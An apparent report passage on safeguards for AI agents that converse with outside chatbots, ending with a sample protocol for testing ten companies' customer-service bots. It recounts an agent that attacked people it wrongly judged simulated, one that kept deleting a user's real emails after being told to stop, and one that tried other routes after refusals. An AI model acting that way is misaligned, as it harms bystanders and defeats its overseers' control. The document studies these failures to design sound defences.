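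AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, the task was hard, and errors in some prompts made it look impossible by legitimate means. An agent asking a shop's bot about refunds has much less reason to look for another route, so the 8% figure shouldn't be read as the share of such conversations that would go wrong.

However, researchers can't rely on the agent to judge what is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model behind most of these actions into simulated versions of the test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves.

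### Which safeguards can researchers trust?

The most familiar safeguard is a human checkpoint. A reviewer can notice that a stranger seems lonely rather than criminal, or that a cheerful reply accepts an offer, but only if they see enough of the conversation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, "Yes, that works for me" is harmless as an answer to a question about delivery times, but costly if it accepts a two-year contract.

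People also approve actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never".

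Standing rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under these rules, participants had approved 133. Yan's figures imply that the rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% when people reviewed each action and 54% when the automated reviewer did. Trained reviewers might do better, but scam-baiting studies don't seem to report how many harmful messages they stop.

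*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and finds that sending every agent action to a person for approval is less safe than sending fewer, because tired reviewers approve without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which actions were approved automatically and 31 in which the approval request didn't make the action's effect clear. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. For a probing agent, those would include anything that makes a promise, gives personal details or departs from the script.

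Narrow permissions are more dependable because they don't need anyone to stay alert. An agent with no card, bank account or stored password can't pay, whatever a message persuades it to attempt. Instructions are a poor substitute. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It then began deleting emails from her real inbox and didn't stop when told to. Australian government guidance on testing AI agents for cybersecurity, *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions and credentials that expire soon and are quick to revoke. But permissions don't limit what the agent writes, which causes most of the harm in a conversation.

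A fixed script deals with that more directly. Lenny could only play recordings, so it couldn't leak a secret, obey a prompt injection or invent an address, although it could still go on too long. But a script can't follow up an unexpected answer, and a bot may recognise it more easily. As a compromise, the LLM can read each answer and choose the next message from an approved list, so a prompt injection can at worst make it choose the wrong message. None of the scam-baiting experiments compared how often scripts and LLMs did harm, but in Bajaj and Edwards's study, ChatGPT accused scammers of running a scam, a mistake that a script would have avoided.

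Limits on messages and time prevent endless conversations, provided that ordinary software enforces them. *LoopTrap* and *Agents of Chaos* are good evidence against relying on the LLM to do so. A tight limit would ruin a study like CHATTERBOX's of slow scams, but would hardly affect a probe that asks about refunds.

Automatic stop rules end a conversation when a specified event occurs, such as a request for card details. Simple text matching is predictable but misses unusual wording. A second LLM could catch more, but the message that misled the first might mislead it too. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Nobody seems to have measured how many harmful messages stop rules catch in live conversations.

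If a reviewer rejects a message as unsafe, the software should also close the chat instead of asking the LLM to try again, because an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another approach. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described an agent that did this after several of its requests were refused.

Without logs, researchers may never learn that the agent did harm, though logs don't prevent it. AISI could count the unsanctioned actions because it had records of all 122 runs. A useful log contains every message, the agent's instructions at the time and the drafts that reviewers rejected, and the agent must not be able to edit it. It should record what the agent did as well as the reasons it gave, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that those reasons could be invalid.

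An incident contact is a named person whom outsiders can reach and who can stop the study. AISI notified the people and companies affected, but only after its own staff had found the problem. No evidence shows how often outsiders would use such a contact or how much harm it would prevent, but it costs almost nothing, and a shop may notice something odd before the researchers do.

### A cautious protocol for 300 conversations

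Suppose ten companies agree to let researchers test their customer-service bots. The researchers want to know whether each bot admits to being an AI and whether it states the company's refund policy correctly. They hold one conversation with each bot every day for 30 days, at times the companies don't know in advance. Each company gives the researchers its current refund policy and promises to report any changes. The researchers give each company the phone number of the researcher in charge.

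The probing agent can read and write in one chat window and do nothing else. It has no browser, email, files, customer account or means of payment, and keeps no memory from one chat to the next. Its persona is a customer who is thinking of buying a jacket, with no name or address. It asks "Am I talking to a person?" and "What's your refund rule if I change my mind?", in random order. The LLM may then choose up to two follow-up questions from an approved list, such as "How many days do I have?" The software sends nothing that isn't on the list, and enforces these stop rules:

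| What happens | What the software does |
|---|---|
| The bot announces a transfer, or an employee joins | Says goodbye, ends the chat and deletes anything the employee wrote |
| The bot asks for personal or payment details | Says the customer hasn't ordered anything, and ends the chat if the bot asks again |
| The bot offers a contract, trial or credit | Declines and ends the chat |
| The bot sends a file, or text that gives instructions to an AI | Ends the chat and alerts the reviewer |
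| The bot asks whether the customer is human | Says that this is an automated test and ends the chat |
| The agent has asked four questions, or ten minutes have passed | Says goodbye and ends the chat |

Some bots will treat the first question as a request for a human. If a third of the chats lead to a transfer and each transfer takes an employee one minute, that comes to about ten minutes per company over the month.

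For the first three days, a reviewer approves every message before it goes out. To check that the reviewer is paying attention, the software mixes in 12 bad drafts, such as one that accepts a free trial, and blocks them whatever the reviewer decides. If the reviewer approves two or more, the researchers repeat the pilot with shorter sessions. After that, the agent runs without approval, but only while a reviewer watches, with three chats open at a time. Each day's ten chats then take about 35 minutes, which is short enough to limit fatigue.

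| Reviewers' work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approving messages in the first 30 chats | 30 × 10 minutes | 5 |
| Watching the other 270, three at a time | 270 × 10 minutes ÷ 3 | 15 |
| Two people checking every answer against the policy | 300 × 3 minutes × 2 | 30 |
| Total | | 50 |

That is ten minutes of human work per conversation, mostly for accuracy rather than safety. A larger study could have people check only a sample of the answers, but someone should still be watching.

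Before the first chat, the researchers test the stop button midway through a trial conversation. If a company withdraws, they stop testing its bot and continue with the others. They halt all testing if the agent sends anything outside the approved list, accepts anything of value or continues after a stop command, or if a conversation is missing from the log. They then tell every company what happened, and resume only after finding the cause, fixing it and repeating the pilot. They also end the study if more than half of the chats in the first ten days go to employees, because it would no longer be measuring the bots.
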